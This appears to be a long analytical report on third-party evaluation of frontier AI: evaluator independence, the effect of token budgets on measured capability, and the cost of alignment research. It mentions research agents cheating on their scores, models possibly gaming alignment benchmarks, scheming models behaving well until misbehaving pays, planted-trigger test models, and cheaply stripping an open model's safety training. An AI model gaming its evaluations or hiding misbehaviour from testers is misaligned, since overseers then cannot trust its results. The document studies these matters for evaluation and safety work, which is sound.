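Chan's remark about staying on a company's good side is also an argument against relying on voluntary access, because an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism.

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

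METR has made a milder version of this point about its own work. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review was only about confidentiality, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, but it valued being able to try this kind of testing without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship.

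Some public evidence counts against the fear that evaluators will keep quiet. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and Apollo complained about OpenAI less than three weeks after announcing its pilot. But outsiders wouldn't know if a group had dropped a criticism or never asked for a sensitive file. Axios didn't name the testers who complained about short windows, and Chan had already left METR when he spoke.

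Employees who help evaluators may also feel at risk. NPR reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the outside investigators' technical contact that summer. The three later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. NPR's account doesn't establish that they were fired because of their work with outsiders.

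### The groups left outside

Embedded evaluation also does little for the many researchers who aren't invited. OpenAI chose four organizations, and a university group that isn't one of them still has to test GPT-6.2 Astra through the public API and pay for its own tokens unless it gets donated credits. The group doesn't need an invitation to test a model that is already on sale, so money can easily limit this kind of work more than permission does. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its web tests because of the cost.

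Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers. Wider access is useful partly because different groups try different things. Four teams working to an agreed scope are likely to miss problems that nobody thought to include.

Embedded groups could help the others by publishing their evidence as well as their verdicts. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditors to certify a company as safe. She wants outside scientists to be able to read the evidence, reach their own conclusions, and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. These scientists also gain less than company employees from moving fast, so they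 might favor stricter safety standards.

The current agreements only partly allow this. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, and the public won't see any results about internal-only models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members will have evidence that other researchers can't check.

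## Can cheap tests show what a model does on a large budget?

Evaluators have to decide when to stop a model that hasn't solved a task yet, whether they work inside OpenAI or at a university with a public API key. If small tests predict what the model would do with a thousand times as many tokens, outsiders need little money to judge it. Otherwise, the people who can pay for long attempts will know things about the model that nobody else does.

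### Capability curves and lower bounds

McFadyen and colleagues build a capability curve from one set of long attempts. For each attempt, they record how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. The curve's value at any budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded within that budget. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and two fail after using 50 million. The model's score is 20 percent at 1 million tokens, 40 percent at 10 million and 60 percent at 50 million.

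A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported a score of 40 percent, and one of the three failures would have been an attempt that went on to succeed with more tokens. The score is only a lower bound on what the model can do until it stops rising with more tokens, at which point it is a fair estimate of the ceiling, at least for that harness.

To judge whether a curve is flat, McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

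remaining growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

If the score rises from 50 to 53 percent over the last doubling of the budget, it is growing at a rate of 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat any rate below 1 point as a plateau.

These curves count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen's team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. *The Capability Frontier* similarly warns that a single run understates what models can do and the best of several noisy runs overstates it. The curves therefore better reflect what a model can do for a hacker, who can see whether an exploit worked, than for a patient, who can't tell which of several diagnoses is right.

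### What happened when the budgets grew

Testers used to lose little by stopping early on cybersecurity tasks, because most models soon got stuck. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular checked whether this was still true of models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

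AISI later extended the work to software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that the latest models scored even higher on the cyber tasks when given more than 100 million tokens, so the earlier cap had been too low for them.

Testing with a small token budget can also make AI progress look slower than it is. AISI estimates time horizons at an 80 percent success rate, instead of the 50 percent that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the best models, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

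The technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues covers seven benchmarks. On five of them, the team tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarized the earlier work when the conversation grew too long. Half of the attempts included feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the rest included none.

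| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt | Budget in the study | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3M tokens | 10M | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | 6 points |
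| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The last column shows the gain on each benchmark per tenfold increase in budget. On this scale, TerminalBench's gain is close to FrontierMath's. The study raised TerminalBench's budget by only 37 percent, which may be why it seems to have little room for improvement, and all six models were still improving on it at the cap. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

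The other two benchmarks are cyber tests, which AISI had run earlier with an overlapping set of models. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, simulates one 32-step attack. With 100 million tokens per attempt, three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off, probably because the attack was too hard for it. Claude Mythos Preview had also leveled off, but it already completed most of the steps, so a flat curve can mean either that a model is weak or that it has nearly finished the test.

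More tokens don't help a model that has stopped looking for a better answer. When models got no feedback, more than 90 percent of attempts on every benchmark in the table except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating itself. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test capped at 5 million tokens. Some agents did much better without the cap, but in 39 of 60 attempts the agent itself declared the task complete. One did so with nearly 4.95 million tokens left and only part of the answers written. For failures like these, a cheap test already shows what the model would do on a large budget, at least until someone improves the harness.

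### Why long tasks need large budgets

A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number rose with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task took millions, and a week-long task runs into billions. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

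AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. The examples fit better if the exponent gives human time as a function of tokens, so that tokens grow somewhat faster than the length of the task. If it gave tokens as a function of human time, an hour-long task would take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the examples go from thousands of tokens to millions.

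Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems use more inference: they take on larger tasks, or they use more computation relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Testers need the same distinction because ten billion tokens may be the minimum for a month of engineering work but a waste of money on a puzzle that the model will never solve.

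A tester can choose a budget based on how long tasks take humans, but only if there are tasks long enough to need that budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a problem that a larger token budget wouldn't fix.

### Brown's case for projection

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who warned that evaluations could come to take longer than training, thinks testers should project the results they can't afford to measure. The No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (June 26, 2026) discusses his essay on the subject. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, contains the main steps of the argument.

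Safety tests check whether a model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but according to Brown they usually run on budgets below $100. A determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference. A low score on the small budget is little evidence of what that state could do, so Brown wants safety tests to project performance at much higher levels of test-time compute. The abstract of Brown's conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, calls for curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and for developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

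The $100 figure makes sense for a single attempt, since whole evaluations often cost thousands of dollars. At that figure, the state's budget is 100,000 times the tester's. Brown also says that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That 10,000-fold drop would be far larger than the fastest yearly decline Epoch AI measured, so the warning time may be longer than he suggests.

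Suppose a model succeeds on 10 percent of attempts with 1 million tokens and on 20 percent with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase adds another 10 points, a tester would project a 50 percent success rate at 10 billion tokens. Now suppose the tester thinks each further tenfold increase could add anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

| Tokens per attempt | Low slope (5 points) | Middle slope (10 points) | High slope (15 points) | Cost at $50 per million |
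|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% (measured) | 10% (measured) | 10% (measured) | $50 |
| 10 million | 20% (measured) | 20% (measured) | 20% (measured) | $500 |
| 100 million | 25% | 30% | 35% | $5,000 |
| 1 billion | 30% | 40% | 50% | $50,000 |
| 10 billion | 35% | 50% | 65% | $500,000 |

Checking the projection with one attempt at one task could cost $500,000, and a single success or failure can't show whether the model's chance of success was 35 percent or 65 percent.

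An uncertainty of 5 points is also optimistic for a small test. If the tester made 100 separate attempts at each of the two budgets, 5 points would be only one standard error of the slope. With the uncertainty in the starting score of 20 percent included, the 95 percent range for the projection would run from about 14 to 86 percent. Narrowing it to 35 to 65 percent would take almost 600 attempts at each budget and cost about $320,000 at the same price. Measuring the result directly with the same precision would take about 43 attempts with 10 billion tokens each and cost $21.5 million.

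Both calculations assume that the success rate follows a straight line. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so a tester might prefer to fit the line to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted rate below that limit. The same two measurements then predict a 74 percent success rate at 10 billion tokens, which is outside the range in the table. METR notes that returns on spending may follow one of several patterns or no consistent pattern, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which.

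The price in the example is high because every token is priced as output. In AISI's cyber tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If the most expensive attempt used the whole budget, it cost at most $1.20 per million tokens. At that rate, 10 billion tokens would cost $12,000 and 1 billion $1,200. Newer models may cost more, but many outsiders could pay for a few attempts of that length. As AISI points out, the expense comes from making many attempts at many tasks.

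### How far forecasts have reached

Researchers have had the most success predicting what happens when a model tries the same thing many times. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average success rate isn't enough to use this formula on a whole benchmark. Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance on each of ten tasks, and another always solves one task and never solves the other nine. Both score 10 percent with one attempt per task. After ten attempts per task, the first solves about 65 percent of the tasks, while the second still solves only 10 percent.

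Forecasters therefore have to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a small share of very hard tasks can determine the shape of the whole curve. Its method uses the spread of difficulties to estimate how fast the failure measure declines, and needs two to four orders of magnitude less inference than the usual approach for the same accuracy.

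Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line to such data on logarithmic axes gives poor predictions. The points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. A trend that dominates over the first few attempts can also give way to a slower one later. Their method fits a distribution of task difficulty and uses more of the budget on the hardest tasks. It was more accurate than the straight line when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem. But Kazdan and colleagues assume that every attempt starts from scratch, so the method doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its earlier mistakes.

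*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, finds that for agents that work for longer, success across a set of tasks rises smoothly with the logarithm of the budget. On a single task, though, an agent usually needs a fairly similar number of tokens each time it succeeds, so its chance of success stays near zero below that number and then climbs steeply. The smooth curve for the whole set is the sum of many such steps.

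Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using 20 attempts, each limited to 1 million tokens. The full evaluation makes five attempts at each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens each, or up to 26.75 billion tokens. Even if every task had needed 20 short attempts, they would have used at most 2.14 billion, less than a tenth as much. This helps an outsider who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last. However, the team found it hard to predict which new tasks newer models would solve, and concluded that evaluators will have to keep raising their budgets. A safety tester often cares about one particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, and average performance gives little information about whether a model can do it.

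These forecasts cover much smaller increases in budget than the one Brown has in mind. The budget in Jorgensen's comparison grew 50-fold. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) makes a different kind of forecast, from the computation used in training. It reports useful predictions up to about a 100-fold increase and unreliable ones beyond that. Going from a $100 test to a $10 million attack is a 100,000-fold increase.

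### Where the line bends or breaks

A projection is too high if the model's performance levels off just above the largest budget tested. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports a plateau among the models from every release period it examined. It also reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so a tester can't assume that a new model will level off at the same budget as an older one.

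Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) followed the decline in detail in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, where a solution can always get a little better. They compared each agent's progress with the simplest alternative, restarting many times and keeping the best result. The best of ten fresh attempts will beat a single attempt 10 times out of 11, and the team used this as the baseline for how much ten times the tokens should help.

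All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At first, some improved faster than the yardstick, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it on average. Extending their early progress in a straight line would have overestimated their performance at those budgets.

The loss was partly avoidable. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues split the 100 million tokens between three sessions. By their ratings, the three-session result should beat one long session about 82 percent of the time and ten short sessions about 89 percent. A plateau may therefore mean that the agent is using its budget badly, and a well-funded attacker could find a better way to use the same budget.

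The best way to spend tokens also changes with the budget, so the strategy that does best in a small test may not do best on a larger budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares several strategies for the same model on 15 hard coding tasks. With about 1,000 tokens, making independent attempts and keeping the best one solved 80 percent of the tasks, while an agent that revised its work after feedback solved 58 percent. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78 percent and the revising agent solved 93 percent.

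McFadyen and colleagues found the opposite change at much larger budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, one deep attempt did better than ten shallower ones until the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Changing the harness can affect results even more, as GPT-6 Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A projection applies to one model in one harness, so it can become invalid as soon as someone publishes a better harness.

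Sudden jumps cause the opposite error by making the projection too low. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes the same S-shaped pattern in models that reason without acting. They almost never succeed when their reasoning is shorter than a solution needs, but past that length their success rate rises sharply and then levels off. If a task needs 200 million tokens, a test that stops at 10 million will show no successes however often the tester repeats it. The result would be the same for a task that the model couldn't solve on any budget.

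METR notes that an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so stopping the first agent after a day doesn't show how the second would have done. Reading a whole curve off one set of long attempts saves money, but it may understate what a model can do on a small budget that it knows about in advance, which would make the slope look steeper than it is. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

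### Rare behavior and long operation

A model's success rate is easier to project than its behavior. The best attempt so far to project behavior is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic. A prompt that gets a harmless reply on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. The researchers estimated the small probability of a harmful reply for each prompt in a test set. They transformed the ten highest values, fitted a line to them, and extended it to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to get a harmful reply.

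When misuse risk among 90,000 prompts was forecast from only 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 percent, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. For a tester who can afford only a few hundred prompts, such a forecast is much better than reporting that no harmful outputs appeared.

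But Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when more people ask similar questions, and they assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones. An attacker who adapts to each refusal breaks that assumption. The models were also from the 2024 Claude 3 and 3.5 generation, and the misuse tests used short replies, so they don't show what happens when one agent works for a month.

Brown says that if models operate for months, the only way to know for sure how one behaves after a month is to run it for a month. In that time, an agent might gain new permissions, summarize its own history many times and encounter situations that no short test includes. A scheming model could also behave well until it had something to gain from misbehaving, in which case its behavior on the first day would show no trend to extrapolate.

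Testing a model directly on a large budget takes time as well as money. If an agent does something dangerous in one out of 100 month-long attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The attempts can run in parallel, but the results still take a month. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after about three months, so a month-long test would take about a third of the time that model was current.

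### An experiment that would settle the matter

Nobody has shown that a cheap test can predict performance across a 100,000-fold increase in budget, and AISI lists forecasting from cheaper attempts as an open question it is working on. Testers could settle the question by publishing their forecasts before paying for the long attempts that would check them.

Researchers could start with the logs of attempts AISI has already paid for. One team would see only the first million tokens of each attempt and predict the success rate at 50 million and which tasks the model would solve. This would cost almost nothing, but it would test only a 50-fold increase. The team would also have to test its method on models it hadn't used to develop it, since newer models respond differently to larger budgets.

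The full version needs new private tasks, including some that would take a person weeks. Testers would run several new models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, in at least two harnesses. Before running attempts with 1 billion tokens, they would publish a 90 percent range for the score at that budget and a probability of success for each task. With 50 tasks and five attempts at each, these long attempts would use up to 250 billion tokens per model and harness, which would cost about $300,000 at $1.20 per million tokens, or $12.5 million at $50. A separate group of month-long attempts would test forecasts of the agents' behavior based on their first day.

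If about nine in ten results fell within the published ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, outsiders could estimate capabilities from the shorter attempts alone. The shorter attempts would cost about $33,000 per model and harness, a ninth as much as the long ones, assuming the same 50 tasks, five attempts at each budget and a price of $1.20 per million tokens. If the forecasts got the average right but missed tasks that suddenly become solvable at larger budgets, cheap tests would be enough to compare models, but someone would still have to pay for long attempts at the most dangerous tasks. If the forecasts of behavior failed, safety researchers would still need to run the month-long tests, even if the capability forecasts were good.

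## Does alignment research need the strongest models at full cost?

A high price could help safety research if it keeps a powerful model from spreading before anyone has studied it. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought considers the first AI systems able to do a person's job. If they cost much less than the person's wages, companies would deploy them at once and could spend the profits on renting chips to run more copies. But systems that depend on heavy inference might at first cost more than those wages. Researchers would then have some time to study the systems, or show them to world leaders, before they transformed society.

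How long this window lasts depends on the AI's starting price and how fast it falls. Suppose a person costs $150 an hour and the AI's price falls 5- to 10-fold per year, the range Gundlach and colleagues measured for a fixed level of performance.

| AI's starting price per hour | Cost of 1,000 hours of study | Time until it costs $150, at 5-fold per year | At 10-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300,000 | 5 months | 4 months |
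| $1,500 | $1.5 million | 17 months | 12 months |
| $15,000 | $15 million | 34 months | 24 months |

The window for studying a system before businesses can afford it is longest when studying it costs most. A university group that waited for the price to fall would miss this window, so only the developer, anyone it invited, and outsiders with a lot of money could use it. ARC Prize, for example, could test the costly o3 preview only with OpenAI's permission.

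For some jobs there may be no window. Ord accepts that AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so its cost has to be compared with wages job by job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train bad behavior out of small models. Their best methods did better than those proposed by human researchers, and the agents cost about $4 an hour in API fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

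### Models that never leave the company

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave another reason to doubt that outsiders would get access to the strongest models. Soon after OpenAI announced o3, he argued that much of the point of an expensive reasoning model is to produce training data for the next one. When the model solves a problem after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train a new model on the clean solution, so that the new model needs less searching to do as well. A developer that expects to have a better model at a tenth of the cost has little reason to use its chips to serve the expensive one to customers. Outsiders may never see the intermediate models, just as Go players never saw the half-trained versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

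Ord describes the same loop in an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero. It played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that looked many moves ahead. Its developers then trained it to predict the moves the search had found. But Ord treats spending extra inference on training as a separate scenario. His study window belongs to the scenario in which customers pay for the extra inference. Whether outsiders get this window therefore depends on how developers choose to use their expensive models.

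So far, developers have sold some expensive models and withheld others. OpenAI sold o1-pro at a very high price, which mildly surprised Gwern, but never sold the o3 preview. Anthropic's employees have usually had better models than its customers. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to estimate that the company's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. The gap fits Gwern's prediction, but holding models back for safety testing would also produce a gap.

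The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the loss of better AIs to study as one downside of holding models back. It suggests that a developer could offset some of this loss by releasing a model to selected outside safety researchers first. Embedded evaluators already get similar early access.

### What each kind of research needs

Alignment researchers use models in quite different ways, and only some of them need the newest one.

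| Kind of research | What it needs | Whether open-weight models are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity | For developing methods, but not for explaining a particular closed model |
| Training experiments | The ability to change the model, and chips to do it on | Often, if the result carries over to larger models |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | Training, and a known flaw to look for | For testing detection tools, less so for flaws that arise by accident |
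| Tests of deception | Many samples from the newest model, preferably with its raw reasoning | Rarely |
| Oversight of strong models by weaker ones | Two models of different ability, and training of the stronger one | For small simulations of the problem |
| Automated alignment research | A strong model as the researcher, and another model to experiment on | For the model being experimented on |

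Interpretability research depends more on access to model weights and chips than on tokens. A model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes and just fits on two H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hugging Face quotes $2.50 per chip-hour, so the two chips cost $5 an hour. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 chips, which would cost $45,000 for a month of continuous use, plus more memory to record the activity being studied. A well-funded university group could pay that, but it could only study open-weight models.

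Small training experiments are also cheap. Each method in Chen's study had about 30 minutes on one H200, which would cost $1.25 at the rate for the older H100. In an early example cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of computation.

Lower API prices wouldn't let outside researchers run experiments at the scale of a frontier training run. If a developer let one researcher use 2,000 chips for a year, the chips alone would cost $43.8 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

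Researchers can deliberately misalign a model to test detection tools. They might train it to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, then check whether a tool detects the flaw. Because they know what is wrong with the model, they can count the tool's hits and misses, which they can't do with a model whose flaws are unknown. A small open-weight model is good enough for a first test.

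It is less useful for studying flaws that nobody planted. Cotra points out that developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether their training has taught the models to game those benchmarks. Finding out would require the kind of training review Apollo proposes.

### Why another model makes a poor stand-in

Tests of deception and other bad behavior measure how a particular model acts. Researchers could substitute an open-weight model for a closed one only if the two behaved alike or differed in a predictable way.

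*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for robots that attend to patients. It found a median violation rate of 23.7 percent among 26 proprietary models and 72.8 percent among 46 open-weight ones. Anyone using the typical open-weight model as a proxy for the typical proprietary one would have overestimated its violation rate about threefold. Age also mattered, and the exception among the proprietary models was an old version of GPT-3.5, with a violation rate of 93.3 percent.

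The difference was reversed in a test of decisions about cancer treatment. According to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), open-weight models tended to be cautious and had hard-failure rates of 4.2 to 7.7 percent, while the more aggressive closed models had rates of 20.6 to 20.9 percent. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to results from open-weight models, because even the direction of the correction depends on the task.

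The cancer study also shows that outsiders can learn a lot for little money. The whole evaluation cost $2.07 for GLM-5 and $3.73 for GLM-5.1, both open-weight models, and a hospital deciding which models to avoid could use the results right away. The evaluation was cheap because the models made decisions on set cases rather than working as agents for weeks.

Researchers also cannot extrapolate from small models to large ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general link between a model's size and how well it resists attacks. Larger models were safer in Google's Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. The families differ in their training data and methods, so the pattern may have little to do with size.

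Stand-ins are probably even less reliable for studying models that hide their aims, which none of these three studies covers. Chen and colleagues defined deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false, and they studied it in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. A scheming agent would have to sustain a deception through a long task and recognize when it was being tested, so a small model may pass a test for scheming simply because it lacks these abilities.

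### Whether a fix carries over to larger models

A treatment for bad behavior can work on many models even if they misbehave at different rates. Chen's team tested this for ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks, each time measuring

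share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half the gap. The team combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark hasn't improved, so an agent that improved only one would score zero. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

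For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held up when the researchers applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior also held up in most cases. Teams of 12 agents, given a week to work directly on larger models, reduced all ten failures together in a 32-billion-parameter model and in a 72-billion-parameter one.

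This is encouraging for outsiders, who could do all of it with public models. But a 4.7-fold difference in size is small. A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be 500 times the size of a 2-billion-parameter model, and its training is also different.

Chen and colleagues did run one experiment on a frontier model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's alignment scores. Those scores covered only the ten failures in the study, so they don't show that the model was aligned in general. The experiment shows that agents can work on a frontier model directly, but it didn't test whether a fix found on a small model would work on a frontier one.

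Another study made that attempt, and it failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

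PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion, both from the open-weight Qwen family. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents worked for five days and reached a best PGR of 0.97. If the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong one would score 80 percent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means that the strong model reaches 64.6 percent, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4 percent.

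The highest-scoring method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. The team then tried one of the agents' better ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

One failure doesn't prove that findings from small models never carry over. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out Sonnet's own judgments well enough, and they didn't try the method that had scored 0.97. But they observe that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them. An outside group with only Qwen models would have had an excellent result but couldn't have found out that it made no measurable difference to Claude.

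Other research on weak supervision gives a reason for caution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found much larger improvements when the two models were close in size, such as two 7-billion-parameter models, than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. The worry is about a very large gap in ability, which even developers can only simulate. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) acknowledges that its experiments differ a good deal from the real problem, because superintelligent models don't exist yet. Outsiders with open-weight models are therefore at less of a disadvantage here than when they test a current product.

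### Strong models as researchers

The two automated studies each examined a small model, but the agents doing the research ran on some of Anthropic's best public models. So the cost of a strong model can limit alignment research even when the model being studied doesn't need to be strong.

The costs are currently modest. Wen's nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in API calls and computing, or $22 an hour. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, running five agents for the full 48 hours would have cost $960 in API fees, at $4 an hour per agent. Giving each agent a chip for that time would have added $600 at the H100's rate. Many academic groups could afford the total of around $1,600 per alignment failure, which excludes any separate costs for grading and monitoring.

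The agents were also cheaper than human researchers. Chen's team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the researchers' ideas did. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Running five agents for that long would cost $128 in API fees, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

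Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of the agents' lead is luck.

More surprisingly, Chen's team found that agents did no better in the 30 runs that started from a human idea than in the 30 where they chose their own direction. Wen's team had found that agents did better when each one started in a different direction, because otherwise they soon settled on a few similar approaches. But Wen's agents ran on an older model, and Chen's could draw on a shared literature survey.

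If human ideas add little, the amount of research a group can do depends more on how many agents it can run. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of work into hours. Running a thousand agents at $22 an hour each would cost $528,000 per day, which a large developer could pay but almost no university could. Developers can also use their internal models before anyone else. If alignment research comes to depend on running many agents, inference costs could concentrate it in large developers far more than they do now.

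The extra agents are limited because they need a score to improve and they look for ways to cheat. Wen's agents found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so they could label the data without solving the research problem. Chen's team monitored 1,601 attempts and threw out the 2.4 percent that involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good tests. Designing tests takes careful thought but little inference, so outsiders could do a lot of it.

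Many alignment questions don't have a score. People can't easily grade whether a model is concealing its goals, and an agent that makes a subtle mistake on such a question might mislead the people checking it. More computing power would help much less with these questions.

### How much AI the researchers inside use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the best public figure for how much AI a developer's own researchers use. In October, the median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, or $876,000 over 365 days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days.

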